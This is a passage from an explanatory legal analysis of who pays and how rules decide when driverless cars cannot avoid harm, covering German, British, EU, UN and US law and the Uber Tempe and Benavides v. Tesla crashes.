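On its own, however, the principle could encourage a company to program the worse response. Suppose braking would cause $200,000 of injury to the pedestrian, while swerving would cause $50,000 of injury to the cyclist. If the company must pay for deliberate swerves but not for hitting someone it could not stop for, braking saves it $50,000 but causes $150,000 more injury. Negligence law would correct this only if a court found that a careful driver would have swerved. Making someone pay for both kinds of injury would be a more reliable solution.

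### The vehicle keeper's liability in Germany

Section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a motor vehicle's keeper to pay compensation when the vehicle's operation kills or injures someone or damages property. The victim does not have to prove carelessness or a defect.

The courts define the keeper as the person who uses the vehicle on their own account and has control over it, whether or not they own it. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026), a government bill on e-scooter accidents, summarises this definition. For a robotaxi, the keeper would usually be the company that runs it. In its 2021 bill on autonomous driving, also published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles for the foreseeable future.

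A pedestrian hit by the taxi can claim medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain and suffering from the company or directly from its liability insurer. She may lose the claim if she doesn't notify the company within two months of learning about her injury and the company's identity. If she was partly at fault, she receives less.

The keeper is not liable if force majeure caused the accident. Bezzenberger (2007), in *StVG-Schema*, defines this as an event wholly external to the vehicle's operation that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. Teaching notes from Universität Augsburg describe it as extremely rare. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is an ordinary part of traffic, so the exception would not apply even if no car could have stopped. A light aircraft landing in front of the taxi would be more likely to qualify. Schwartz (2021) thinks a cyberattack on an automated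 car probably would not, because such attacks are becoming common enough to expect.

Proof that the crash was unavoidable is therefore no defence against a claim by the pedestrian or the cyclist. If the taxi hits another car, the two keepers normally share the loss according to how far each vehicle caused it, but a keeper owes the other nothing if the accident was unavoidable. Under the Act, an accident counts as unavoidable only if the keeper and the driver both took every care the circumstances required and the accident did not result from a defect or failure in the vehicle.

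The Act also caps what a keeper owes without fault. For deaths and injuries in one accident, the limit is normally €5 million, but it rises to €10 million when an automated driving function caused the harm or an autonomous one was operating. In the same cases, the limit for property damage rises from €1 million to €2 million. If a driverless taxi injured 12 people and each had losses of €1.2 million, their claims would total €14.4 million, but under the €10 million cap each would receive about €833,000. They could pursue the rest under ordinary law if they proved fault.

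Keepers of vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h are generally exempt from this liability, but the legislature has excluded autonomous vehicles from the exemption while they are driving themselves. A bill that the German government introduced in the Bundestag in May 2026 would also remove the exemption for e-scooters, but it would not change the rules for robotaxis.

Once the company or its insurer has paid, it can try to recover the money from others liable for the same injury. If a faulty sensor caused the crash, the manufacturer could be liable. If the taxi hit the cyclist because the pedestrian carelessly stepped out, she may have to contribute. If nobody else was at fault and nothing was defective, the company and its insurer bear the loss.

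### The insurer's liability in Britain

In Britain, Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay for death, injury and property damage when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. If the vehicle belongs to a public body exempt from compulsory insurance, that body pays instead. Clyde & Co's *Automated Vehicles on UK Roads* (2025) describes the insurer's liability as "quasi-strict".

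The cyclist should have little difficulty claiming, since the taxi turned into him. The pedestrian's claim is less certain if the taxi drove carefully and braked perfectly. The 2018 Act covers accidents that an automated vehicle partly caused, but it does not define causation, so the insurer could argue that she alone caused the collision by stepping out. In Germany, she would only have to show that her injury arose from the taxi's operation.

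Her own carelessness can also reduce her compensation. A court calculates the reduction by treating the taxi's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault and comparing it with her own carelessness. That comparison is awkward if the taxi did nothing that would count as a fault in a human driver. A judge might then reduce her compensation heavily, so she could receive little even though the system does not require her to prove carelessness.

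The insurer cannot refuse to pay her on the ground that the taxi company failed to install an important update. But it can recover the money from the company, to the extent the policy allows, if the missing update directly caused the accident and the company knew or should have known that the update was critical to safety.

Once a court or a settlement has fixed the amount the insurer owes the victim, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer in the same way. If the insurer recovers more than it paid, it must give the victim the difference. The outcome of the injured cyclist's claim against the insurer would depend on why the taxi swerved.

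| Why the taxi swerved into the cyclist | Whom the insurer could pursue after paying him |
|---|---|
| A supplier's defective sensor reported an obstacle that was not there | The supplier |
| A pedestrian carelessly stepped out | The pedestrian, although she may have little money |
| A human driver carelessly pulled into the taxi's lane | That driver, whose own insurer would normally pay |
| A child too young to be at fault ran out, and the taxi responded well | Nobody |

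In the last case, the cost remains with the taxi's insurer, which will try to recover it through premiums. The taxi company and its passengers therefore pay in the end, even though the cyclist never has to sue the company.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains amendments to this scheme. The 2018 Act applies only to vehicles on a list kept by the Secretary of State. *Automated vehicles* (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026) explains that the minister had discretion over which vehicles to list. The amendments would replace the list with an authorisation, and a vehicle would count as driving itself whenever an authorised automation feature was engaged. They did not take effect when Parliament passed the 2024 Act, and section 2 of the 2018 Act still had its original wording in July 2026. Until they do, someone injured by a driverless taxi that is not on the list has to rely on ordinary negligence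 and product liability claims.

In *Liability to Licensing*, Simmons & Simmons expects the government to introduce the detailed regulations during 2026 and 2027. Hogan Lovells reports that the new framework still compensates victims first, but who must insure a driverless vehicle will depend on who owns it and on the operator's licence. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* says the government is considering a duty to keep important data for up to 39 months. That is slightly longer than the three years an injured person in England normally has to sue.

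### Reasons to make operators pay

The simplest argument is that a company that profits from an activity should pay for the injuries the activity causes. The Deutscher Bundestag bill applies this reasoning to companies that rent out e-scooters. It cites insurers' figures showing that rental fleets make up about 20 per cent of scooters in use but cause about 40 per cent of the damage to third parties. People may ride each rented scooter more often, so these figures don't prove that rented scooters are more dangerous per kilometre.

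A company can also spread losses that would ruin one person. Suppose a fleet makes 50 million trips a year and, despite every reasonable precaution, injures six people, causing $3 million in losses. If the company pays, each trip costs it 6 cents more, whereas the injured people would otherwise lose an average of $500,000 each.

Economists also consider how liability affects the number of trips the company provides. Suppose a late-night trip is worth 4 cents more to its passenger than it costs to run, ignoring accidents, and its expected harm to other people is 6 cents. A company liable only for carelessness will offer the trip, but one that has to pay for all the harm will not, because the expected harm exceeds the benefit. The German government used the same argument for e-scooters, predicting that fleets would add vehicles only where the extra benefit exceeded the extra accident costs.

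Operator liability can also improve the software without requiring a court to identify a better design. In the earlier example of the parked vans, slowing down cost 1.4 cents per trip and prevented 5 cents of expected injury. A company that had to pay for every injury would have a reason to slow down even if no claimant's expert suggested it. If slowing down prevented only half a cent of expected injury, the company would keep its speed and compensate the few people it hit.

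These incentives depend on the company controlling the design and paying according to its own crash record. A small operator that licenses its software from another firm may be unable to change how its taxis pass vans, though it could bargain for better software or switch suppliers. Insurance can also weaken the incentives if every fleet is charged the same premium, because a company then gains little by preventing an injury. Premiums should therefore reflect each fleet's crashes and how its vehicles drive.

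When no option is safe, reducing a victim's compensation for her own fault can also make the more harmful option cheaper for the company. Suppose the pedestrian was 80 per cent to blame for stepping out. The company would owe her $40,000 of her $200,000 loss if the taxi hit her, but would owe the innocent cyclist his full $50,000 if it swerved. Hitting her would cost the company $10,000 less, even though her loss is four times his. Some people would accept this because she created the danger. But a legislature that wants taxis to minimise injuries cannot assume that operator liability will achieve that.

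### Higher costs and unequal treatment

The main objection to making a company liable for every injury is that it might charge more or introduce its service later, even if its vehicles are safer than human drivers. Marchant and Bazzi give a similar warning about stricter standards for machines.

Whether operator liability puts a safer robotaxi at a cost disadvantage depends on how much human drivers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a human-driven taxi causes 20 cents of expected injury per trip, but its owner pays for only 5 cents because victims cannot prove that the rest resulted from carelessness. A robotaxi causes 6 cents, and under operator liability its operator pays for all of it. The robotaxi's liability costs are then 1 cent higher per trip, although it is much safer. If the taxi owner paid for 12 of the 20 cents, the robotaxi would have a 6-cent advantage. The objection to operator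 liability is therefore strongest where victims of human drivers receive little compensation.

In Britain, someone hit by a careful human driver generally recovers nothing from that driver, and can complain that someone with the same injury may recover from an automated taxi's insurer. Supporters of the scheme can reply that fault is harder to prove against software than against a driver. That is a good reason to help victims who cannot find out what went wrong, but it does not justify the difference when everyone agrees that neither the taxi nor the human driver did anything wrong.

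A legislature could remove both objections by making the keepers of conventional vehicles liable without fault as well. The human-driven taxi's owner would then pay for all 20 cents of harm, and the safer robotaxi would have a 14-cent advantage per trip. Germany already applies section 7 to both kinds of vehicle, although the liability caps still differ. If a human had been driving the taxi that injured 12 people at the parade, the keeper's liability without fault would have been capped at €5 million, and each victim would have received about €417,000 instead of €833,000.

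## Rules that legislators have set in advance

Liability rules determine what a robotaxi company pays after a crash, but a legislature can also specify in advance how the company's vehicles must respond when every option harms someone. Germany and the European Union have done this in binding law, while the United Nations and Britain are preparing more general standards.

### The German rules

The German Ethics Commission proposed rules for unavoidable accidents in 2017. It put human life ahead of animals and property. It prohibited distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing some people to save others. But it accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable.

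The commission's members could not agree on how these statements fit together. Their report cites the Constitutional Court's ruling on hijacked aircraft, which counts against sacrificing anyone. It also gives an argument like Schuster's, that a rule which lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest even of the people who later die because of it. The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. But it thought reducing the number of victims might be permissible where several people are already in immediate danger, such as when a car is sliding towards three people and can still steer so that it hits only one of them.

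In 2021 parliament put some of these ideas into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. An autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm,
- takes account of the importance of the interests at stake when it cannot avoid harming one or another, with human life as the highest priority, and
- gives no further weight to personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

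Section 1d of the Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, includes this equipment in its definition of an autonomous vehicle, so a car without it cannot qualify as one.

A decree added a rule about passengers in 2022, after a Mercedes representative said the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Under the rule, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering people outside must not treat those people's protection as less important than the occupants'.

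### What the German rules leave undecided

These rules clearly require a taxi to hit a fence rather than a pedestrian, and forbid it from choosing between two pedestrians by age. But they do not determine whether the taxi at the street parade should brake and kill five spectators or swerve and kill the man on the pavement.

An engineer who favours swerving could rely on the first requirement, since one death is less harm than five. The third requirement does not rule this out, because the size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it. She could also point out that parliament left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another. Her opponents would reply that most German legal scholars derive such a ban from the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, so parliament had no need to repeat it. Both readings are plausible, and a manufacturer has to choose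 one before any court has ruled on the question.

The priority for human life is also unclear, because the Act does not specify how large a risk of death must be before it outweighs a severe injury. Suppose braking would certainly leave a pedestrian paralysed but would not kill her, while swerving would harm nobody except for a 0.1 per cent chance of killing a cyclist. If life has absolute priority, the taxi must paralyse the pedestrian to spare the cyclist that very small risk, a result most people would probably reject.

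### The EU regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving driverless vehicles that work in a predefined area, as most robotaxis do, or on a fixed route. It contains the same ban on weighing personal characteristics as the German Act, and the same protection for people outside the vehicle. In an emergency, the system must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise the risk to everyone. Neither law mentions the number of people at risk.

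It adds that the system should take account of how vulnerable each road user is. This makes sense when the choice is between a pedestrian and the occupants of a car, who have seat belts and airbags. But a young child may also be more vulnerable than an adult in the same collision, and age is a personal characteristic. It is also unclear what a car should do if it must hit one of two cyclists and only one wears a helmet. Hitting the helmeted cyclist would probably cause less harm, but would penalise him for being careful.

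A different clause matters more for the taxi passing the parked vans. It requires the system to show "anticipatory behaviour" to reduce risk when a critical situation could develop, and gives hidden pedestrians and cyclists as an example. The taxi's duty therefore begins before anyone steps out. The clause does not specify a speed, so a court would still have to decide whether 40 km/h was too fast.

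Automated parking is subject to a much stricter rule. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment the European Commission adopted in March 2026, limits self-parking cars to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in their path ahead. No car can do this at every speed. With the taxi's brakes, a car travelling at 30 km/h would hit a child who stepped out 3 metres ahead. It could stop in time only at about 17 km/h or less. In practice, the rule therefore requires cars to drive slowly enough that a no-safe-option state hardly ever arises. That is reasonable in a car park, where people are rarely in a hurry, but it would bring city traffic almost to a halt.

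The amendment did not change the clauses on unavoidable harm. According to the amendment, EU approval for other driverless vehicles is still limited to small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year.

### The United Nations regulations

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and has already come up for its reference drivers, is more specific about swerving. As Hölzer summarises it, a car may take evasive action only if

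- this is at least as safe for its occupants and other road users as braking,
- it does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path, and
- it does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

If these conditions applied to the taxi at the parade, it would have to brake whether five or fifty people were standing in its lane, because swerving would hit the man on the pavement. The conditions would therefore make the number of victims irrelevant, even though they never mention it. However, the regulation does not cover driverless taxis, and its drafters were thinking mainly of motorways.

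A broader text, UN Regulation 185, will cover automated driving systems in general. A UN forum approved it in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying agreement that they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027.

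It requires a driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as the British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* explains. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), it relies less on tests with a fixed pass mark than on the company's safety management, the evidence the company presents and its monitoring of vehicles on the road. This approach suits rare emergencies because regulators could never test every arrangement of pedestrians, vans and cyclists.

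Comparing the taxi with a careful driver helps judge how it approached the vans, but helps much less once the taxi must hit either the pedestrian or the cyclist, because careful people have no settled practice for choosing between them. Courts have tended to forgive whichever reasonable choice a driver makes in a split second, so an engineer cannot learn from their rulings which choice to program.

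The drafters have also discussed whether animals should count as road users, which an expert from Sentient Futures, an animal advocacy group, proposed in May 2026. Others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts agreed to discuss the proposal further in July. Including animals would not have to put them on a level with people, but it could affect what a car must do to avoid a dog when no person is in danger.

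### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles. The transport secretary must consider it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely enough for public roads. The government must write the principles with the aim of making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads safer overall.

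The government published a draft in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles*, which proposed the standard of a careful and competent driver. This is higher than the standard of an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had considered the careful and competent standard too low for machines, but manufacturers replied that nobody had defined a higher one that could be measured. The government also declined to set a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because trials in Britain would be too small to show whether a vehicle met it.

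Three of the ten draft principles are relevant to unavoidable harm. Vehicles should predict hazards and act in time to avoid or minimise harm. They should interact safely with everyone, particularly people most at risk in a collision, and be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people. They should also minimise risk to all road users without "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group".

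The last principle could limit a rule that counts lives. In the earlier example, where some city residents always walk alone, swerving towards the smaller group saved lives overall but put those residents at greater risk. They could argue that the added risk was disproportionate. The company could reply that, under the draft, vehicles should also minimise harm. The draft does not specify which aim should prevail.

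The consultation ran until September 2026. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), the government expects to complete the wider regulatory framework by late 2027.

### The United States

No known American federal or state law specifies how a driverless car should choose between victims. If a driverless car's driving system fails, Arizona requires the car to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe. This rule does not cover a working car that must hit either a pedestrian or a cyclist.

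American officials helped draft a parallel UN text, Global Technical Regulation 26. In January 2026 the American representative said that the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The text would bind American manufacturers only if the federal government adopted it in domestic law.

### Should public opinion fill the gap?

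In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that legislators should decide these cases and should consider public opinion, but not through a simple vote. According to Hölzer, they start from a method that supports a policy more strongly the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories, then add human rights as a tie-breaker.

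For example, Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that cars should ignore age, because human rights law prohibits age discrimination in most countries. Studies of public opinion and moral theories both give conflicting answers. The Moral Machine, an online experiment with millions of participants, found a strong preference for saving younger people, but in a smaller study that let people choose equal treatment, 61.1 per cent did so. A utilitarian might save the young because they have more years left, while a Kantian would reject any distinction based on age.

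Surveys can mislead legislators about public opinion if they force participants to choose who is harmed. When participants had to choose a victim, 79.7 per cent preferred to save people of high social status, but only 12.7 per cent did when they could choose equal treatment instead.

The tie-breaker is less useful for deciding whether numbers count, because Kirchmair himself thinks that the European Convention on Human Rights leaves this open. If Hölzer is right that Kirchmair and Paulo reversed the survey figures on this question, public opinion supports their answer less than they thought. They would then have to rely more on moral theory, where the disagreement began.

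Hölzer welcomes public involvement but argues that surveys and laws must reflect what cars can do. Current systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status. Schuster expects that future systems may be able to count the people in another vehicle and estimate their ages, so a ban on using such information may matter more then.

A car can also treat people unequally without being programmed to. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and training data may contain too few examples of some groups. A taxi might therefore brake later for a child than for an adult even though its software gives age no weight. Engineers can reduce this problem by labelling children in the training data and measuring how well the system detects them. A ban on weighing personal characteristics should allow this work, since the ban's purpose is to prevent cars from selecting victims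 by age.

### Testing a rule to brake

Hölzer proposes braking by default for technical reasons, and argues that it also fits the rules Paulo and Kirchmair recommend, including reducing risk, obeying traffic law and limiting deliberate killing. He also thinks that most dilemmas would arise because somebody broke the law, and that moving the danger onto people who obeyed it is questionable. In the smaller study, 53.1 per cent of participants preferred to spare people who had followed the rules even when they could choose equal treatment.

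But braking is sometimes clearly worse than swerving. Suppose a taxi with one passenger is travelling at 70 km/h on a country road when three children run out 25 metres ahead. If it only brakes, it will hit them at about 38 km/h. It could instead steer into the side of an empty van parked in a lay-by. Assume each child would have a 15 per cent chance of dying if the taxi hit them, and the passenger a 1 per cent chance if it hit the van. Braking then causes 0.45 expected deaths and swerving causes 0.01.

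The German rules favour swerving because the van is only property and the taxi may not treat the children's safety as less important than its passenger's. But UN Regulation 157, read literally, would prohibit the swerve because the taxi would hit another vehicle. That prohibition is sensible on a motorway, where the other vehicle probably has people in it, but it would be a bad rule for this road.

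The braking rule can lead to more expected deaths than swerving even when it is uncertain whether swerving would endanger someone. For example, someone might be standing beside the van, hidden from the taxi's sensors, and would have an 80 per cent chance of dying if the taxi swerved. Swerving would still cause fewer expected deaths than braking unless the chance that someone was there exceeded 55 per cent.

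A better argument for braking is that the software may raise false alarms, for example by mistaking a shadow for a child. Braking for a shadow usually does little harm, but swerving for one causes a crash that has a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger. Each correct swerve prevents 0.44 expected deaths, so 44 swerves for shadows would cancel the benefit of one correct swerve. If the software produced 100 false alarms for every real emergency, a rule to swerve would cause more deaths than it prevented.

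The distance matters too. If the children were 32 metres ahead instead of 25, braking would slow the taxi to about 12 km/h. If each child then had a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, braking would cause 0.003 expected deaths, fewer than hitting the van would.

Braking should therefore be a default with exceptions. Hölzer would accept evasive action once a car can predict the results well enough, so his disagreement with Paulo and Kirchmair is partly about how soon that will happen. A regulator could allow a car to swerve only if the expected reduction in harm exceeds a fixed margin, and set that margin using the software's measured rate of false alarms. Paulo and Kirchmair say that regulation "needs to talk to code", and a margin of this kind would meet that requirement. Legislators would still have to decide separately whether a car may kill an uninvolved person to save five others.

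### Compliance and breach in a later lawsuit

Safety regulations generally set a minimum, so a company that followed all of them usually does not have a complete defence in court.

| Type of claim | If the vehicle complied | If it broke a relevant safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence in the United States | Evidence of care, but a jury can still find carelessness | Establishes carelessness in many states, unless the company has an excuse |
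| Design defect in the United States | Evidence that the design was acceptable | Generally makes the product defective as regards the risk the rule addresses |
| EU Product Liability Directive | One of the circumstances the court considers | The court presumes a defect, which the company can rebut |
| Claim against a German keeper or a British insurer | No defence | The victim does not need to prove a breach |

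The directive allows a full defence if the product was defective *because* it complied with a legal requirement. If a binding rule prohibited the taxi from swerving into the empty van, and it therefore braked and killed the children, the company could argue that the law required the fatal response. It could not argue this under the German Act, which requires it to reduce harm but does not specify how. Legislators therefore take on more responsibility for the results when they specify a response more precisely.

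A similar issue arises in the United States when a state-law claim conflicts with a federal safety standard. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, complying with a standard does not exempt anyone from ordinary liability. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. The standard in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) also offered a choice, but the Court allowed a claim over a seat belt because preserving that choice was not an important aim of the regulators. If federal regulators ever let companies choose between braking and swerving, their reasons could determine whether an injured cyclist can sue over a company's choice.

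In Britain, a breach of the Highway Code does not by itself make a driver liable, but either side can use the Code as evidence. Courts might treat the Statement of Safety Principles similarly. The consultation suggests that regulators could use the principles when investigating incidents or imposing sanctions, but does not discuss lawsuits between private parties.

A breach also matters only if it contributed to the injury. Suppose the taxi's software unlawfully gave more weight to younger people, and the taxi hit an older pedestrian. If she was the only person in its path and it braked as hard as it could, the unlawful weighting did not contribute to her injury. She would do better to rely on the EU rule about anticipating hidden pedestrians. If she showed that driving at 40 km/h breached that rule, the court would presume that the taxi was defective.

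The records that regulators require may not be precise enough to prove this. The EU regulation requires the system to log when an emergency response begins, but the timestamp only has to be accurate to within one second. At 40 km/h, the taxi travels about 11 metres in that time, which is further than it was from the pedestrian when she appeared. Her lawyers would also need the crash recorder's more detailed data or the company's own logs.

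Compliance with these rules offers the least certainty in a criminal trial. The engineer who approved the swerve at the parade could show that section 1e did not prohibit her rule, but a German prosecutor could reply that the section did not authorise killing the man on the pavement. Under the usual German view, an engineer who programmed the taxi to brake would be at less risk of conviction, even though five people would die instead of one.

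## When the system hands the emergency to a person

Legal rules about braking and swerving usually assume that the car itself responds to the danger. Many cars instead rely on a human to take over, and the human may then have no safe option. The signal to take over, called a transition demand, can come too late, or not at all if the system fails silently. The system's design can also let the person's attention lapse, so that she is not ready to take over.

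### Two seconds' notice

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself at 80 km/h while the woman in the driving seat reads her email, as the law allows. A lorry has broken down in her lane, and when it is 44 metres ahead, the car sounds an alarm for her to take over. She needs 1.5 seconds to look up, understand the problem and press the brake, and the car then slows at 7 m/s².

| Time after the alarm | Distance to the lorry | What she is doing |
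|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 44 m | Reading |
| 0.5 s | 33 m | Looking up |
| 1 s | 22 m | Realising that the lorry is not moving |
| 1.5 s | 11 m | Starting to brake |
| About 2 s | 0 m | Hitting the lorry at about 66 km/h |

Swerving may be no better, because she has had no time to check the next lane, where a motorcyclist is overtaking. The car could have stopped by itself instead of handing her a danger she could not deal with. If its brakes act after 0.3 seconds, it needs only about 42 metres to stop.

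She could plausibly rely on the sudden emergency doctrine, since she did nothing to cause the danger. The fault more likely lies in the design decision to have the car sound an alarm at that point instead of braking. If people need three seconds to take over, the alarm must sound at least 102 metres from the lorry, or 4.6 seconds away. UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds after a transition demand before the car begins to stop by itself, although the car may begin at once after a severe failure.

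Her position would be much weaker in a Level 2 car, because she would have had a duty to watch the road throughout. Reading email would then be prior fault, and the defence would probably fail even though the last two seconds were the same.

### What Uber's system detected in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. The safety driver at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

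| Seconds before impact | The driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back from braking | |
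| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane, when she was walking across the road.

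Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or applying the brakes more abruptly than the system normally allowed. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber said it added this delay because false alarms could make its cars brake violently. But the software did not alert the safety driver when the delay began. If it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

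Those limits may be the only reason the collision was unavoidable. When the system detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. The police calculated that it could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. A one-metre margin is too small to prove that the car would have missed her, but immediate full braking would have made any impact far less severe.

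Volvo's own emergency braking system might have done better, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could receive conflicting commands. Uber could still have let its own system brake hard in an emergency, as it did after the crash.

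The alert came far too late for Vasquez to use, because it left her only a fifth of a second to respond. About 19 minutes earlier, when the system warned her that it was switching itself off, it had taken her three seconds to take over.

### Why prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber

But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The NTSB found that she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. It concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. The road had street lighting, and investigators who visited at the same time of night could see considerably further than the car's video suggests. Marchant and Bazzi reached the opposite conclusion to the NTSB's, partly because they mistakenly understood the road to be unlit.

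The NTSB also blamed decisions Uber had made before the trip. The company had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and it rarely checked the recordings of its safety drivers. It had done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying close attention to a machine that usually works. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so a safety driver could easily come to expect another uneventful trip. The agency also criticised Arizona for having no process for vetting such tests, and noted that Herzberg had crossed unlawfully.

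In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She did not explain her reasons in detail, and the NTSB did not adopt its final report until that November. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

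Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. The offence fits Vasquez's earlier conduct because she created such a risk by looking away from the road, whatever she did in the last second. An emergency defence would have had little chance for the same reason. No court had to consider one, since she pleaded guilty and Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's relatives.

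No judge or jury decided whether Uber's design was defective. Herzberg's family would have had a strong claim, because the braking delay, the discarded tracking history and the late alert were all choices Uber could have made differently. A criminal case against the company would have been harder, because prosecutors generally have to connect the fault to the state of mind of particular people. Even so, the NTSB's findings raise a serious question about whether anyone at Uber knew how little the system protected pedestrians if the safety driver looked away.

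### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

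*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out facts that neither side seriously disputed. Autopilot limited itself to 45 mph on this road, but McGee had overridden the limit by pressing the accelerator. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a visual alert.

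At 62 mph, the car was then about 46 metres from the Tahoe and needed about 55 metres to stop, even if McGee braked instantly. If he had taken one second to respond, he would still have hit it at about 51 mph. The alert came too late to prevent the crash, but he should not have needed it. He admitted that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

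Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, alleging that Autopilot was defective and that the company had failed to warn drivers properly. Tesla (2025) summarised the alleged design defects and its replies in a post-trial motion.

| Alleged defect | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on this road, although the manual said to use its steering function only on highways and limited-access roads | More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only one used a map to restrict where it worked |
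| The car checked whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, but not whether he was watching the road | Only four cars used cameras to monitor drivers' attention |
| The car did not brake for the Tahoe, although it had detected it | No emergency braking system of the time was designed to respond to a vehicle outside the car's lane, and one that did would raise more false alarms |

The second alleged defect seems the most serious. McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so the system did not treat him as inattentive while he looked for his phone on the floor. In the three months he had owned the car, he also had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He often cleared them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Other companies' practices only partly answer this allegation, because Tesla's own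 records showed that the lockout was not changing his behaviour.

Causation was harder to prove. The claimants' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented it. The parties agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash during its last five seconds. This agreement favours Tesla if a court looks only at those five seconds, but the claimants' case was about how Tesla had designed Autopilot years earlier.

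In August 2025 the jury attributed 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. It infers that the jurors accepted the claims about where Autopilot worked and how it monitored drivers. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors had also heard allegations that Tesla deleted data from the crash, which the company denied. The size of the award is therefore a poor measure of how much the jurors blamed the handover to McGee.

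Tesla did not raise sudden emergency as a ground in its post-trial motion. The doctrine would not have suited its argument that McGee's recklessness caused the crash.

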